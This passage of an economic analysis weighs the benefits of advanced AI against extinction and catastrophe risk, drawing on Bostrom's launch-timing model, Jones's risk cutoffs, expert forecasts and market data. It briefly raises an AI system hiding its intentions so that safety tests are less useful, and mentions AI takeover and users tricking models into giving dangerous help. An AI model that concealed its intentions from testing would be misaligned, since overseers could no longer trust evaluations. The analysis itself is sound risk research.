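t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p₀ is the risk today, r is the rate at which it falls (about 0.105 for 10% a year), and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the result is negative, the best time is now. With safety improving by 10% a year, people should launch once the risk has fallen to about 19%, however high it was at first.

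Bostrom then adds discounting, better quality of life after the launch, and diminishing value of extra years. The table shows the effect of each. Its second column follows from the paper's formulas, and the waiting times are Bostrom's own results.

| Version of the model | Highest risk at which launching now beats never launching | Best wait if risk is 20% and falls 10% a year | If risk is 50% and falls 10% a year | If risk is 50% and falls 1% a year |
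|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | None |
| With a 3% discount rate | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Life after launch is also twice as good | 72% | None | 6.7 years | None |
| Extra years also have diminishing value | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

Discounting makes the biggest difference. At 3% a year, an expected 1,400 years of life is worth 33 undiscounted years, and an expected 40 is worth 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice what people already have, instead of 35 times as much. If life would be better after the launch, that favours launching sooner, because waiting delays the improvement.

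Very slow safety progress can also favour an early launch, because waiting reduces the risk so little. In the most complete version in the table, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, the best time to launch is when it is still 47.9%. If the risk starts at 5% and falls by 10% a year, launching immediately is best in all four versions.

Bostrom concludes that even substantial risk aversion doesn't radically change the results, but the paper tests this with only mild risk aversion. It uses a parameter that works like γ but applies to years of life instead of consumption, and sets it to 0.26, a value from research on how people value length of life. Someone with that value would still accept a 40% chance of immediate death to double their remaining life. Anyone who finds that reckless should expect longer waits than the table gives.

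#### Pausing at the end

Bostrom expects a burst of progress in safety research once researchers have the finished system to study and can use it to help them. He therefore advises developing the system quickly and then pausing before launch, which he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, the system is five years away and an immediate launch would carry a 20% risk. The risk falls by 5% a year until the system exists, then at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months and 25% for the following year, and more slowly after that. The best plan is to pause for about nine months once the system is ready. If people could also speed up its development, it would be best to build it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years.

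The advice to hurry depends on the assumed rates of safety progress. If having the finished system didn't make safety research much faster, finishing it early would save some people from dying of ordinary causes but add little safety.

Tests add another reason to pause, because people can launch early if a system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, testing shortens the average wait before launch from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the average risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. People are still better off, since they no longer wait years for systems that look safe. But the modelled chance of failing a test equals the system's true risk, and tests would be much less useful if a system could hide its intentions.

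Competition also makes pausing hardest at the end of development. A leading developer can use its lead to take extra precautions, but Bostrom estimates that current leads are a few months. If the US and China were level, they might agree to suspend large training runs for a limited time and let inspectors check that their biggest computing centres were idle. Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could push the work into secret or military projects, or let computing power build up and cause a sudden jump in progress when the pause ended.

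### People who are not yet born

The most controversial choice in Bostrom's paper is to count only people alive today. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström finds this especially odd because Bostrom's earlier work emphasised the vast number of people who might live in the far future. Bostrom openly acknowledges that the paper leaves this perspective for later. Häggström calls that a motte-and-bailey tactic, in which someone makes a bold argument and retreats to a modest one when challenged. He worries that policymakers will take the bold version literally.

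The best time to launch depends heavily on whether we consider individual lifespans or humanity's survival. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) takes humanity's point of view, so the risk of waiting is the chance that something else wipes out humanity first, which is far smaller than one person's chance of dying. Suppose that chance is 0.1% a year, an invented number, and safety work reduces AI risk by 10% a year. The reasoning behind Bostrom's formula then implies launching when the AI risk falls to about 0.9%, whereas people who care only about their own lifespans would launch at 19%.

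Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept an extinction risk of a few percent. But it would be rational for selfish actors to accept a higher risk, so better safety techniques might not always reduce the danger. Someone who would refuse to launch an advanced AI at a 40% risk might launch it once safety research had lowered the risk to 15%.

Jones also counts future generations but reaches 50% because the planner in that model must launch now or never, so refusing the gamble denies long lives to everyone who will ever be born. If later generations could get the same medicine from a safer system, they would lose nothing from a delay of a few decades.

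#### What living people care about

The objection holds even if people who don't exist yet have no rights. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit points out that people already alive want more than long and pleasant lives for themselves. They want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand.

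Bostrom replied to each point:

- People do care about their children, which favours waiting, but they also care about their parents, which favours hurrying.
- The wish that the world should not end belongs in a separate analysis of how to minimise extinction risk.
- AI could help people understand the world, much of which is already a mystery to most of them.

Bostrom doesn't endorse the narrow view as the whole of ethics. It may be one part of a more plausible view, and he thinks it is useful to study one part at a time.

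The second reply is to accept most of the objection. If people value humanity's survival as much as the rest of their own lives, in addition to valuing their own future, the highest acceptable risk falls from 44% to 28%, assuming a 3% discount rate and no improvement in quality of life. If they value humanity's survival ten times as much as the rest of their own lives, it falls to about 7%. Without discounting, the two limits would be 94% and 76%, so even strong concern for humanity's survival doesn't always outweigh the prospect of living 1,400 years.

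It is hard to establish how much people care about future generations. One participant in the discussion argued that falling birth rates, low savings and weak climate policy are signs that people care mainly about the living. The same person cited a survey in which most respondents, when unprompted, didn't consider extinction uniquely bad. Another participant objected that if earlier generations had followed the reasoning in Bostrom's model, they would have risked everything for tiny chances of immortality and might well have wiped us out. This is a strong objection to the narrow view as a general rule, but no earlier generation had a technology with a serious prospect of ending ageing.

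Häggström also objects that the paper does not address consent. Requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, so he proposes requiring agreement from a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom told Kulveit that working out the consequences of a choice is separate from saying who should make it, just as a doctor can explain the odds of an operation and leave the decision to the patient. That is a fair defence of the calculation, but unlike a patient, a government or company that launches superintelligence would be deciding for everyone.

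### Who gains, and how soon

An average may also not show who receives the extra years. If only 3% of people got 1,400 years and everyone else kept their 40, the average would be about 81 years. Bostrom's basic condition would then allow a 50% risk of killing everyone, even though 97% of people would face that risk without gaining any extra years.

Bostrom mostly considers a different inequality, in how much people have to lose. Someone with ten years left to live has a better reason to gamble than someone with 60. In the basic model with a 3% discount rate, the first could accept a risk of up to 76% and the second only 34%. The old, the sick and the poor should therefore prefer an earlier launch, and so should a government that gives extra weight to the worst-off. Bostrom does not address whether the country that builds the AI would keep most of the benefits, which is an important question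 for a state deciding whether to race.

One reply is that a person has had a full life by about 70, so the extra centuries add little. This would favour waiting, because the young would have the most to lose. Bostrom answers that people tire of old age mainly because of illness and loneliness, which the AI is supposed to remove. Even now, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over in one study would give up at most one month of a remaining year in return for excellent health.

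The model also assumes that death rates fall as soon as the launch succeeds. Bostrom expects medicine from slightly weaker AI to arrive slowly, since new treatments need long clinical trials and then have to reach billions of people. If treatments were also slow to arrive after superintelligence, taking 20 years, the highest acceptable risk with 3% discounting would fall from 44% to about 21%. Without discounting, it would barely change.

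Ageing might also become treatable without superintelligence. For a system that already exists and has a 50% initial risk, Bostrom calculates a best pause of 1.3 years. If other medicine had already lowered death rates to the level that gives a 1,400-year life expectancy, the best pause would be 6.3 years, or 14.9 years with a 1.5% discount rate. Bostrom gives no probability for such a breakthrough, though much of the case for hurrying depends on how unlikely it is.

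### What forecasters expect

Forecasts of AI's effect on health are far more modest than Bostrom's assumptions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tenth LEAP survey, the median expert forecast that US life expectancy, now 79 years, would be 85 in 2100 if AI progress is slow and 95 if it is rapid. The ten-year difference is large by historical standards, since US life expectancy rose by about 13 years between 1946 and 2023. But many panelists thought the rich would get more of the improvement than the poor.

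The panel also forecast deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, which together killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. The median expert expected 1.65 million deaths in 2050 with slow progress and 500,000 with rapid progress. Many forecasters doubted that new treatments discovered by AI would make much difference soon, because poverty and weak health systems keep the death toll high. Others thought AI could help by making poor countries richer.

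If every death counts equally, preventing 1.15 million deaths a year offsets a yearly extinction risk of only about 0.014% in a world of eight billion people. Counting years of life instead would raise that figure somewhat, because malaria mostly kills young children.

The life-expectancy forecasts can go straight into Jones's simplest example, with no discounting and a fixed number of births. Raising a lifespan from 85 to 95 years justifies a one-time extinction risk of up to

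1 − 85/95 ≈ 10.5%

compared with 50% for a doubling. This is only an illustration, since it treats forecasts for one country in one year as permanent lifespans for everybody. It also compares rapid AI progress with slow progress, not with a world without AI, so the 10.5% applies to the extra risk that rapid progress brings.

The calculation leaves out higher incomes and better health during the years people would have lived anyway, both of which would raise the cutoff. A small chance of ending ageing altogether, which a median forecast can easily omit, would also raise it. Discounting would lower it a lot, because the extra ten years come at the end of life. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a newborn's gain from living to 95 instead of 85 would justify a risk of only about 2%.

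The LEAP experts' 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 under rapid progress is close to the 10.5% cutoff. But their forecast covers any disaster that kills more than a tenth of humanity, while the cutoff is for one that kills everyone.

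## Errors that arise when the estimates are combined

The expected cost of a 10% chance of catastrophe depends heavily on how many people the catastrophe kills. If extinction would cost about $13,000 trillion, as it does with lives valued in proportion to world income, the LEAP experts' forecast could mean any of these:

| Assumption about the catastrophe | Average share of humanity killed | Expected cost |
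|---|---|---|
| It always kills everyone | 100% | $1,300 trillion |
| It kills everyone in a quarter of cases and a fifth of humanity in the rest | 40% | $520 trillion |
| It always kills exactly a tenth | 10% | $130 trillion |

The quarter in the middle row comes from the 2022 forecasting tournament, where the AI experts' median estimate for extinction was about a quarter of their median estimate for catastrophe. The fifth is a guess. If only the expected number of deaths matters, as in Jones's model, a 10% risk of catastrophe in the middle row is equivalent to a 4% risk of extinction, well below the 10.5% cutoff.

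Permanent loss of control is harder to convert into a cost because it need not kill anyone. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) cites a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The paper's model covers only extinction. Suppose extinction accounts for 4 of those 10 percentage points and would cause a loss of 1,000, while loss of control accounts for the other 6 and would cause a loss of 200. The expected cost is 40 + 12, or 52. Treating all 10 points as extinction would overstate it as 100.

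The remedy is to ask about each outcome separately, make sure the outcomes don't overlap, and give each its own loss. Someone still has to choose the loss of 200 for the outcome that everybody survives, because the value of a statistical life assigns no cost to it.

### Large gains and large dangers in the same future

Jones suspects that if AI raises growth a lot, the existential risks may also be real. "Maybe those two things go together," he says in the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research article *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?* If he is right, combining a growth forecast that assumes powerful AI with a risk forecast that doesn't will make AI look much too attractive.

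In an invented example with two scenarios, a catastrophe costs 1,000 and wipes out the prize:

| | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the scenario | 80% | 20% |
| Prize if no catastrophe follows | 20 | 200 |
| Chance of catastrophe | 1% | 20% |
| Expected prize minus expected cost | 9.8 | −40 |

The unconditional risk of catastrophe is 80% × 1% + 20% × 20%, or 4.8%. An analyst who applies this average to the rapid scenario, with its prize of 200 and catastrophe loss of 1,000, gets an expected value of 190.4 − 48, or about 142. The risk in that scenario is 20%, so the correct figure is 160 − 200, or −40.

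Using unconditional figures for both still gives the wrong answer. Weighting the results in the last row by the chance of each scenario gives slightly less than zero, while the unconditional figures give 95.2% × 56 − 48, or about 5, which makes AI seem worth having on balance. The average prize of 56 is misleading because most of it comes from the scenario in which people are least likely to survive to enjoy it.

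Doing the whole calculation within each scenario and averaging only at the end avoids combining estimates that rest on different assumptions. For example, the LEAP panel's forecast of 5% growth in 2050 under rapid progress should be paired with its 5% risk of catastrophe by 2050 under rapid progress, rather than the unconditional risk of 2%.

Scenarios remove only part of the error because each one covers many possible futures. Within the rapid scenario, a world growing by 10% a year could be more dangerous than one growing by 3%, and separate medians for growth and risk can't show this. Growiec and Prettner link growth and risk more closely, since both explosive growth and the danger follow an AI takeover in their model, but they acknowledge that the model doesn't allow for random growth rates after the takeover. The link could also be weaker than Jones suspects, because an AI that reliably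 does what people want is both safer and easier to put to work. Some of the largest gains might therefore come in relatively safe futures.

### Medians, means and a few high answers

Surveys usually publish the median answer to each question, and it is tempting to multiply one median by another. Suppose three forecasters give both a probability of disaster and the loss it would cause:

| Forecaster | Probability | Loss | Expected cost |
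|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 500 | 5 |
| B | 5% | 1,000 | 50 |
| C | 10% | 100 | 10 |

The three forecasters' median probability is 5% and their median loss is 500, which gives a product of 25. But their median expected cost is 10, and the mean is about 22. The product combines B's probability with A's loss, a pair of estimates that none of the three gave. Multiplying the mean probability by the mean loss gives the mean expected cost if the forecasters' probabilities are uncorrelated with their losses, but there is no such rule for medians. It is safer to multiply each forecaster's probability by their own loss and then average the results, which requires the individual answers and not just the published summary.

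The choice of average matters even for a single question. The five forecasts of 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 40% from the start of this report have a median of 1% and an arithmetic mean of 9.3%. A third option is to convert each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p), take the geometric mean of the five odds (the fifth root of their product), and convert the result back into a probability, which gives 1.7%.

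| | All five forecasts | Without the 40% | With 0.0001% in place of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 9.3% | 1.7% | 9.3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.7% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Median | 1% | 0.75% | 1% |

One person's answer accounts for most of the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean of odds is less sensitive to that answer but much more sensitive to very low ones, and a single answer of zero would make it zero. This sensitivity to low answers is a problem for questions about extinction, where answers of one in a million are common.

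The best average depends on why the forecasters disagree. If one of the five is right and nobody knows which, the arithmetic mean is the correct probability. If they all have the same evidence and their odds are too high or too low by random factors, the geometric mean of their odds makes more sense because those errors tend to cancel out.

Some evidence favours medians. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, which scores the institute's 2022 tournament, reports that the median forecast improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation over individual forecasters. But those were short-run questions, so the result can't settle whether 1% or 9.3% is the better estimate for a catastrophe. A decision that depends on which estimate is used is therefore not robust.

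### Counting the same thing twice

A growth forecast may already include the chance of disaster, in which case reducing it again for that risk counts the risk twice. Suppose an economy will produce 100 if all goes well, but has a 10% chance of a disaster that reduces its output to zero. Its expected output is 90. An analyst who takes the 90 as the prize and multiplies it by the 90% chance of avoiding disaster will wrongly get 81.

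The error is smaller for medians than for means. If growth is equally likely to be anywhere between 1% and 7% without a disaster, the median and mean are both 4%. Adding a 5% chance of a disaster in which the economy shrinks by 20% a year lowers the median to about 3.8% and the mean to 2.8%. The growth forecasts from LEAP and from Karger and colleagues are medians, so a small chance of catastrophe probably hasn't reduced them much. Asking forecasters for growth assuming no catastrophe would remove the doubt.

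Analysts can also count the loss from a death twice. What people will pay for safety already reflects the income they hope to live to enjoy, so an analyst who values each life at $10 million shouldn't also add the dead person's lost consumption.

A related mistake is to credit a decision with gains that would have happened anyway. Suppose advanced AI brings the world an expected gain of $60 trillion and a 5% risk of a $1,000 trillion catastrophe. The catastrophe's expected cost is $50 trillion, so AI as a whole is worth having. But a government that rushes the next model might add only $2 trillion to the gain while raising the risk by 0.3 percentage points, which adds $3 trillion to the expected cost. Rushing is then a bad choice, but it would look like a good one if the full $60 trillion were compared with the extra $3 trillion. The opposite mistake is to blame one country for the full 5%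 risk, when most of it would remain if that country stopped developing AI.

### What interest rates can reveal

Financial markets might seem to offer a way around surveys, since investors lose money when they are wrong. Chow and colleagues start from a standard formula for the real interest rate, which is the rate after subtracting inflation. With the extinction risk written separately, it is

r = ρ + δ + γ × g

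where ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly chance of not surviving, g is the growth of consumption per person, and γ is the risk aversion coefficient. (Chow and colleagues include δ in ρ and write 1/σ for γ.)

Someone who expects to be much richer in 20 years has little reason to save, because an extra dollar will mean less to them then. Someone who expects to be dead has no reason to save either. In both cases, borrowers have to offer more interest to persuade people to lend. With γ at 1 and impatience at 1%:

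| Growth per person | Yearly chance of extinction | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 2% |
| 3% | 0% | 4% |
| 1% | 2% | 4% |
| 2% | 1% | 4% |
| 30% | 0% | 31% |

A real interest rate of 4% could mean that investors expect a boom, a serious risk of extinction, or some of each. A low rate is more informative, since it suggests they expect little of either. When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first presented the argument online in 2023, real interest rates for 30 to 50 years ahead were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

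The formula seems to work for ordinary growth. Chow and colleagues use inflation-linked bonds and surveys of professional forecasters covering 89 countries, and find that higher expected growth goes with higher long-term real rates. But uncertainty about growth lowers rates, because people save more as a precaution. In a version of the formula that includes this uncertainty, with γ at 2, a standard deviation of 10 percentage points lowers the interest rate by two points. New products could also keep extra money valuable to very rich people, in which case rapid growth wouldn't raise rates but extinction risk still would.

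#### Bond yields around new models

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) study US government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields, the interest rates investors earn on these bonds, fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for weeks.

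The results were compared with 5,000 sets of randomly chosen dates from the same years. With a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, a change this large would happen by chance about 4% of the time, after correcting for the number of bonds tested. With 30 days on either side, it would happen 13% of the time.

Andrews and Farboodi also split the releases by whether the median forecast date for general AI on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, moved closer or further away around each release. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases where the date moved closer, but showed no significant change around the 13 where it moved further away.

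This is the opposite of what the simple formula predicts if better AI makes investors expect more growth or more danger. Taken at face value, with γ at 2, each release lowered either expected yearly growth by 0.049 points or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. An extreme outcome is either extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters. The second figure is twice the first because the formula multiplies growth by γ but not the chance of an extreme outcome. Either change would move bond yields by the same amount, so yields can't be used to tell which one happened.

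The second figure is hard to believe if it refers to extinction. The LEAP experts put the overall risk of catastrophe by 2050 at 2%, or less than 0.1% a year. Each of the 30 releases would have to remove more than that entire yearly risk.

Andrews and Farboodi consider other explanations:

- AI may shift wealth towards people who own shares, while the people whose savings determine bond prices expect to become poorer.
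- The gains may go to rich households, which save more of their money and buy more bonds.
- Faster growth may make US government debt safer. However, the price of insurance against a US default didn't move in a way that supports this.

In the first two cases, yields could fall even though investors expect AI to make the economy grow faster.

Comparing the prices of ordinary and inflation-linked bonds that mature on the same date partly isolates extinction risk. Both would be worthless after extinction, so a change in that risk alone shouldn't affect the ratio of their prices. The ratio did move for bonds with long maturities, which suggests that something besides extinction risk also changed. But this evidence is fairly weak, and the method doesn't show how much of the fall in yields came from growth. The bond results are reasonable evidence that investors think AI matters for the whole economy,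 but they can't put a number on either the economic prize or the expected catastrophe cost.

#### Share prices and investment

High prices for AI shares aren't a reliable measure of the prize either. In *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), investors buy these shares partly as insurance against losing income to AI. The paper models a sudden leap in AI that raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share of it, so that household consumes 25% less than before. AI companies do well in this situation, so households are willing to pay extra for their shares.

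If the leap has a 1% chance of happening each year and never causes extinction, AI shares cost 26.5 times their yearly dividends, compared with 13.3 for other shares. If a fifth of such leaps kill everyone, the multiples fall to 20.5 and 12.0, because shares can't insure anyone against extinction. AI shares are then about 1.7 times as expensive as others, relative to dividends. But the model gives the same ratio for a 0.8% yearly chance of a leap with no extinction risk. An investor looking only at this ratio couldn't tell whether the yearly risk of extinction was 0.2% or zero.

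AI agents wrote most of the paper, and Chen warns in the preface that one result, about households blocking AI development, is incorrect as written. That result isn't part of the share-price calculation, which is an illustration with chosen inputs, not an estimate of what investors believe.

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) looks at spending instead. The five largest US technology firms invested $380 billion in 2025 and were expected to invest about twice as much in 2026. The firms risk bankruptcy unless profits grow to match, so their managers presumably expect a lot of growth. But a firm's investment pays off only in futures where it still has customers, so a manager could be quite worried about extinction and still build data centres.

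### Forecasters' record on AI progress

Even a calculation that avoids all of these errors needs the right weight on each scenario, and forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the progress AI later made on four tests, and experts gave 24.6%. One of the four was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, to which superforecasters gave 2.3% and experts 8.6%. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that both groups had been too optimistic about green hydrogen and capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology.

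Later forecasts had the same problem. Todd describes a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median date for AI solving a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054, but OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026. Todd himself had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by the end of 2026. His prediction was more optimistic than most, but AI reached 94% by September.

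Forecasters have done better over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* finds that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, almost exactly right. The biggest miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

This record is a good reason to put more weight on the rapid scenario, at least for research and software, though progress in robotics could still be slow. In LEAP's slow scenario, AI in 2030 still rarely solves hard research problems in new ways, but AI has already gone beyond that in mathematics.

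Raising the probability of the rapid scenario raises both expected growth and the overall risk of catastrophe. Suppose, for simplicity, that progress will be either slow, with 2% growth in 2050 and a 1% risk of catastrophe by then, or rapid, with 5% growth and a 5% risk. If the chance of rapid progress rises from 20% to 50%, expected growth goes from 2.6% to 3.5% and the overall risk from 1.8% to 3%, even though the four conditional forecasts haven't changed. Someone who is right about what powerful AI would do can therefore still get both combined estimates wrong by badly misjudging how soon it will arrive.

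A little evidence bears on the conditional forecasts themselves. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, but AI improved faster than they had assumed. They may therefore have overestimated how quickly a given level of capability raises output, though firms might just need more time to adopt AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute found essentially no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-run questions and their estimates of long-run risk. The fact that experts were less wrong than superforecasters about AI progress is therefore weak grounds for trusting their higher estimates of catastrophe. More accurate AI timelines would probably narrow the gap between the two groups' risk estimates without closing it, since superforecasters in the 2022 tournament still gave a much lower risk than the experts when they assumed that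 very powerful AI would arrive by 2070.

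## Which stake grows faster as capability rises

Jones's risk cutoff can show how the prize grows because it converts any gain into the extinction risk that a planner would accept in return. The cutoffs below come from his formula and assume that AI does not improve health and that growth without AI would be 2% a year.

| Growth with AI | Log utility (γ = 1) | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 9.7% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
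| 5% | 18% | 3.2% | 1.3% |
| 10% | 36% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 20% | 56% | 5.9% | 2.2% |
| Infinite | 100% | 7.1% | 2.6% |

When γ is 2, growth of 5% justifies almost half as much risk as infinite wealth would. Doubling growth from 10% to 20% raises the justified risk by only one percentage point.

The curve flattens because utility has a ceiling. When γ is 2, average utility over the future is 7 − 2/(2 + g), where g is growth in percent a year. Raising growth from 2% to 3% adds 0.1, while raising it from 10% to 11% adds about 0.013. With log utility the average is 6 + g/2, so every extra point of growth adds 0.5. The log column rises more slowly near the top only because a probability can't exceed 100%.

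Health gains can make the curve steeper. With γ at 2 and growth held at 2%, halving the death rate justifies a risk of about 26%, and ending ordinary deaths justifies about 51%. Eliminating the remaining half of deaths adds twice as much utility as the initial halving because it takes life expectancy from 200 years to no natural limit, though discounting keeps the total utility finite.

The gain in power over rivals doesn't have to level off as capability rises either. No state can do better than total dominance, but a small improvement in AI could be worth more than all earlier improvements combined if it revealed where a rival's submarines were. This makes the prize curve steeper for a single state but not for the world as a whole.

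### How the danger grows

In the Forecasting Research Institute's expert forecasts, an AI-caused catastrophe is five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow progress. The difference is four percentage points by 2050 and eight by 2100.

Whether the prize or the danger grows faster in proportion depends on how fast the economy would grow without AI, which the panel didn't forecast. The danger rises fivefold between slow and rapid progress. Economic growth rises two and a half times, from about 2% to 5%, but most of the 2% would probably happen without AI. If the economy would grow by 1.8% a year anyway, slow progress adds 0.2 points and rapid progress adds 3.2, which is 16 times as much. If it would grow by 1%, they add 1 and 4 points, so the prize grows only fourfold. Comparing the absolute increases from slow to rapid progress avoids this problem.

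The slow and rapid scenarios also bundle dozens of abilities together. The biosecurity experts' forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics are more specific, since they cover 13 capability scenarios for 2028. In one, AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. The median expert thought the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would then rise from 0.3% to 1.25%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

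The experts then assumed that two safeguards were in place:

- AI companies keep their strongest models on their own computers and stop users from tricking them into giving dangerous help.
- The law requires firms that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders.

With both safeguards, the median risk fell to 0.4%. They removed about nine-tenths of the added risk without making the AI any less capable. How fast risk grows with capability therefore depends on the level of precaution, and a government has some choice about that level.

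The precautions also have to be in place in time. Most of the experts thought AI wouldn't match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. The experts had said this ability would raise the yearly risk to 1.5%, so by their own reasoning the 0.3% baseline was already out of date.

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates the cost of a similar danger in dollars. It assumes AI helps plan attacks and raises the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points. The yearly risk of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which adds 12,000 expected deaths a year, valued at about $100 billion. That is roughly 0.1% of world output, and AI could easily be worth more. The estimate is very uncertain, and it is higher if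 AI also helps discover new viruses, but ordinary economic gains can plausibly outgrow a danger of this size. It is harder to compare those gains with disasters that kill a large part of humanity.

### Slow against rapid progress

The panel's forecasts can go into Jones's model as a rough test. If progress is rapid instead of slow, growth in 2050 is 5% instead of about 2%, and American life expectancy in 2100 is 95 instead of 85, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. With γ at 2, these gains justify the following extra risks of extinction:

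| What rapid progress adds | Highest acceptable extra risk |
|---|---|
| Faster growth only | 3.3% |
| Longer lives only | 5.9% |
| Both | 8.9% |

The added risk of catastrophe by 2100 is eight percentage points. If every catastrophe killed everyone, faster growth alone would fall far short of justifying that risk, but faster growth and longer lives together would just justify it. If catastrophes killed 40% of humanity on average, the added risk would be equivalent to a 3.2% risk of extinction, which is almost exactly what faster growth alone justifies. If they killed 10% on average, it would be equivalent to a 0.8% risk of extinction, which either gain alone would easily justify.

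Two of the model's assumptions inflate the prize. People get the faster growth and longer lives immediately, not in 2050 and 2100, and the extra years are spread over all ages instead of falling mostly in old age. The model also inflates the danger by treating it as immediate, though much of the forecast risk falls after 2050. Given these simplifications, a margin of one percentage point is too small to support a conclusion.

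### The same comparison in dollars

A calculation in dollars is a useful cross-check because it doesn't need a ceiling on utility. Surveyed economists forecast US growth of 3.5% a year in the late 2040s if progress is rapid, and 2.5% with everything taken into account. Suppose the economy grows at the higher rate instead of the lower one for 25 years. Starting from $85,000 per person, with a constant population, the extra output adds up to about $450,000 for each American. At $10 million per life, four extra percentage points of catastrophe risk cost $400,000 per person if the catastrophe kills everyone and $40,000 if it kills a tenth of the population.

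| Assumptions | Gain per American | Cost per American |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies, no discounting, every dollar counts equally | $450,000 | $400,000 |
| 40% die on average | $450,000 | $160,000 |
| A tenth die | $450,000 | $40,000 |
| Everyone dies, 3% discount rate | $270,000 | $280,000 |
| Everyone dies, log utility | $270,000 | $400,000 |
| Everyone dies, γ = 2 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
| A tenth die, γ = 2 | $165,000 | $40,000 |

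Discounting reduces the gain more than the cost because growth compounds, so most of the extra output arrives near the end of the 25 years, while the calculation spreads the risk evenly across them. A higher γ also shrinks the gain, because Americans would be nearly twice as rich by the end of that period even without the extra growth. With γ at 2, an extra dollar would then be worth about 29 cents to them in today's terms. A higher γ hardly changes the cost, since the utility of a year of life can rise only slightly as people get richer.

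The growth figures don't quite match the risk figures. The four points of risk are the difference between rapid and slow progress, but the 2.5% growth forecast already allows for some chance of rapid progress. If growth under slow progress is 2%, the gain in the first row rises to about $650,000. But Americans consume only about two-thirds of what the economy produces, and counting only consumption would cut the original $450,000 to around $300,000. Either adjustment is larger than the $50,000 difference between the gain and the cost in that row.

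The severity of the catastrophe matters most in this table. If it kills a tenth of people, the gain is four times the expected loss even with γ at 2, but if it kills everyone, most reasonable adjustments favour caution.

### What two scenarios can't show

Even perfect forecasts for slow and rapid progress would not cover what happens between them. Suppose every catastrophe kills everyone, γ is 2, and growth is 3.5% at a halfway point. Going from slow progress to the halfway point then justifies 2.1 points of extra risk, and going from there to rapid progress justifies another 1.2.

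| Risk at the halfway point (1% with slow progress, 5% with rapid) | Added on the way to halfway | Added from halfway to rapid | Best place to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 0.5 points | 3.5 points | Halfway |
| 3% | 2 points | 2 points | Halfway, but only just |
| 4.5% | 3.5 points | 0.5 points | Slow progress |

All three rows are consistent with the same two forecasts. In the last row, a country that had already gone halfway by mistake should continue, because it would already face most of the danger.

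The economists did forecast growth under moderate progress. Their medians for 2025–29 were 2.0%, 2.6% and 3.3% across the three scenarios. These are almost evenly spaced, but capability has no natural unit, so nobody can say whether moderate progress is halfway between the other two. The scenarios also don't cover AI far beyond the rapid one, where the danger might level off, fall, or rise much faster than before.

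### Whether the danger has to keep rising

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that faster technological progress often lowers the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, even if it raises the danger for a while.

Faster progress can reduce the total risk of extinction by shortening a dangerous stage of technology. Suppose humanity has to pass through a stage with a 1% yearly risk of extinction. The chance of surviving is about 61% if the stage takes 50 years, and about 78% if progress is twice as fast and it takes 25. If progress stops during the stage, extinction is eventually certain.

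In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, doubling the level of technology doubles the yearly risk if nobody acts to reduce it. But people can give up consumption to make technology safer, and halving the share of potential consumption they keep cuts that risk to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. A society whose technology doubles could therefore keep its old living standard, spend all its added wealth on safety, and face half its original risk.

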